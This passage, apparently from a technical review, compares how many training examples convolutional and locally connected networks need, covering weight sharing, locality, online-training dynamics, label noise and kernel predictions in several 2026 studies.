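In the kernel limit, pooling is equivalent to training on shifted copies of every example. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for networks that learn features. The target function applies one hidden filter at r cyclic shifts and adds up the results. The inputs are Gaussian, and r grows more slowly than √d. The filter is as long as the input, so the task does not test locality.

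They trained three setups with online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once. These were a network with one shared filter, a network with independent filters, and the same independent network with the loss for each example averaged over all r shifts. They then counted the examples needed before a learnt filter reached a fixed correlation with some shifted copy of the hidden filter.

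The number of examples needed depends on the lowest degree p in the polynomial expansion of the target's nonlinearity. For p of at least three, the shared and augmented networks need about d^(p−1) examples and the independent network about r·d^(p−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,024, r = 16 and p = 3, these are about one million and 17 million examples. For a purely quadratic nonlinearity, the individual copies cannot generally be identified, but finding the subspace they span takes about d examples for the shared and augmented networks and rd for the independent network. Augmentation does not change the average gradient, but it makes the gradient less noisy, which allows larger steps. The bounds hold for particular step sizes and apply to finding the filter, not to reaching a low test error.

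### Exact equations for online training

Mori and Weber (2026) followed the whole course of training in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, instead of bounding the result at the end. Their inputs have m positions with D features at each, like the channels in a deep layer of a CNN. The teacher has one filter, which spans a few neighbouring positions and wraps around at the edges, and it sums the filter's responses over all positions. The student is either a CNN of the same form or an LCN with a separate filter at each position, and its filters are at least as wide as the teacher's. Training is again online, so the number of steps equals the number of examples n.

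The student's error depends on its weights only through the dot products between student and teacher filters and among the student's own filters. For a CNN student whose filter spans three positions and a teacher whose filter spans two, these dot products fill two tables with 6 and 9 entries, however large D is. As D grows with m fixed, random fluctuations in the tables vanish, and the entries follow a closed set of ordinary differential equations in the ratio n/D. Mori and Weber derived the equations for a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity. Single simulated runs with D = 1,000 already follow the predicted curves.

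When the features at different positions are uncorrelated, the LCN goes through exactly the same sequence of errors as the CNN but needs m times as many examples. Each example updates the CNN's shared filter from all m positions, but updates each LCN filter from only one. The result holds at any learning rate because the noise that each step adds to the filter also accumulates m times faster in the CNN. The two students must start with matching dot products, which random starting weights satisfy up to fluctuations of order 1/√D.

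Locality has a smaller effect in this model. A CNN whose filter has the teacher's width learns the teacher from order D examples, while one with a wider filter needs order D log D because it has more than one correct solution. If the filter is one position too wide, for instance, the teacher's filter can sit at its left end or its right end. The equations are symmetric under reflection, and random starting weights favour one end by only about 1/√D. The student first settles into a compromise that overlaps equally with both solutions, and its error stops falling. The small initial imbalance then grows exponentially, so the filter takes a time proportional to log D to settle at one end. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically and did not prove it. They expect the same result for nonlinearities with a linear component, and they expect other nonlinearities to need more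 than order D examples even at the right width.

### Correlated positions and noisy labels

To model the resemblance between parts of an image, Mori and Weber also gave every pair of positions the same correlation c. The exact factor of m then disappears. In a run with four positions and c = 0.5, the LCN learned faster than the CNN from the same number of examples.

Noise in the labels makes the comparison clearer. With a constant learning rate η, online training never settles completely, because each noisy label pushes the weights away from the solution. For small η, teacher weights with a mean square of one and label noise of variance σ², the final errors are

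- LCN: (ησ²/π) · m/√3
- CNN: (ησ²/π) · [m/√3 + m(m − 1)c/√(4 − c²)]

At c = 0 the CNN and the LCN have the same final error. At c = 0.5 the CNN's final error is 2.3 times the LCN's with four positions and 7.7 times with sixteen. The LCN's filters have independent errors, which partly cancel when the network adds up its responses. The CNN has the same filter error at every position, so on correlated inputs its output errors have the same sign more often and add up.

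This comparison puts the CNN at a disadvantage by using the same learning rate for both students. The CNN learns faster at small learning rates, so it can use a smaller one and reach a lower final error, which is proportional to the rate. When Mori and Weber gave each student its best constant rate for a given number of examples, the LCN did better in short training runs and the CNN in long ones. They derived an approximate formula for the crossover that agrees well with the numerical solution. With four positions, filters one position wide and σ² = 1, the formula puts the crossover at c ≈ 0.24 n/D. At a correlation of 0.5, the CNN overtakes the LCN after only about 2D examples.

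Simulations with ReLU units gave the same pattern at equal learning rates. The factor of m held only when there was no correlation, and the CNN's final error grew with c while the LCN's did not.

### Comparison with the kernel predictions

Weight sharing with pooling gives a saving close to the factor of m found for kernel regression. Mori and Weber find a factor of exactly m for uncorrelated positions, Waber and colleagues find a factor of r, the number of shifts, and the bounds of Lahoti and colleagues come close to m when each patch has many more variables than there are patches. All these networks sum their responses over positions, as pooling does, so each example gives several chances to learn the same filter.

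Correlation also weakens the effect of weight sharing in both settings, as the kernel calculation with two correlated patches showed.

The CNN in Wang and Wu's task has no pooling and halves the number of positions at each layer until one is left. At infinite width, it therefore has the same kernel as the corresponding LCN. However, Wang and Wu's bounds for the finite CNN and LCN differ widely, because a finite CNN can use one filter that works at every position.

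Such a CNN can benefit from weight sharing even when the target is not shift-invariant. Wang and Wu consider targets that depend on a few variables anywhere in the input. To pick out variable 4 of 8, the first layer keeps the second variable in each pair (2, 4, 6 and 8), the next keeps the second in each remaining pair (4 and 8), and the last keeps the first. Each layer needs only one shared filter, so the number of weights grows with log d, and about log² d examples are enough. In their test, a six-layer CNN with four channels learned such functions of 4,096 variables from 400 noiseless examples, whether the relevant variables were close together or far apart. By the theorem in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, a deep convolutional kernel needs about d² examples to learn a product of two distant variables, or about 17 million here.

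The log² d bounds apply to the network that minimises a penalised training error, and Wang and Wu did not prove that gradient descent finds it. They trained the CNN in their test with Adam and no penalty, which suggests that ordinary training can succeed on at least some of these targets.

Locality also plays a different role in the proofs. It sets the exponent in the kernel simulations, but in the task of Lahoti and colleagues it reduces the number of examples needed by about as much as weight sharing does, and in that of Mori and Weber by only a logarithmic factor. Much of this difference comes from the targets. The kernel simulations use rough random functions and a fixed d. The proofs about trained networks mostly use targets that one or a few filters describe completely, and concern how many examples are needed to find those filters, or to reach a fixed error, as the input grows. A trained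 network can learn to ignore unneeded positions within a wide filter, which a fixed kernel cannot do because its eigenvalues are set before training.

None of these proofs covers rough targets, so they do not show whether locality would still determine the exponent for a network that learns features. The inputs they assume are also simpler than photographs, where correlations between pixels fall with distance. Mori and Weber have so far solved their equations only for equal correlations between all pairs of positions, though the equations allow any pattern of correlation.
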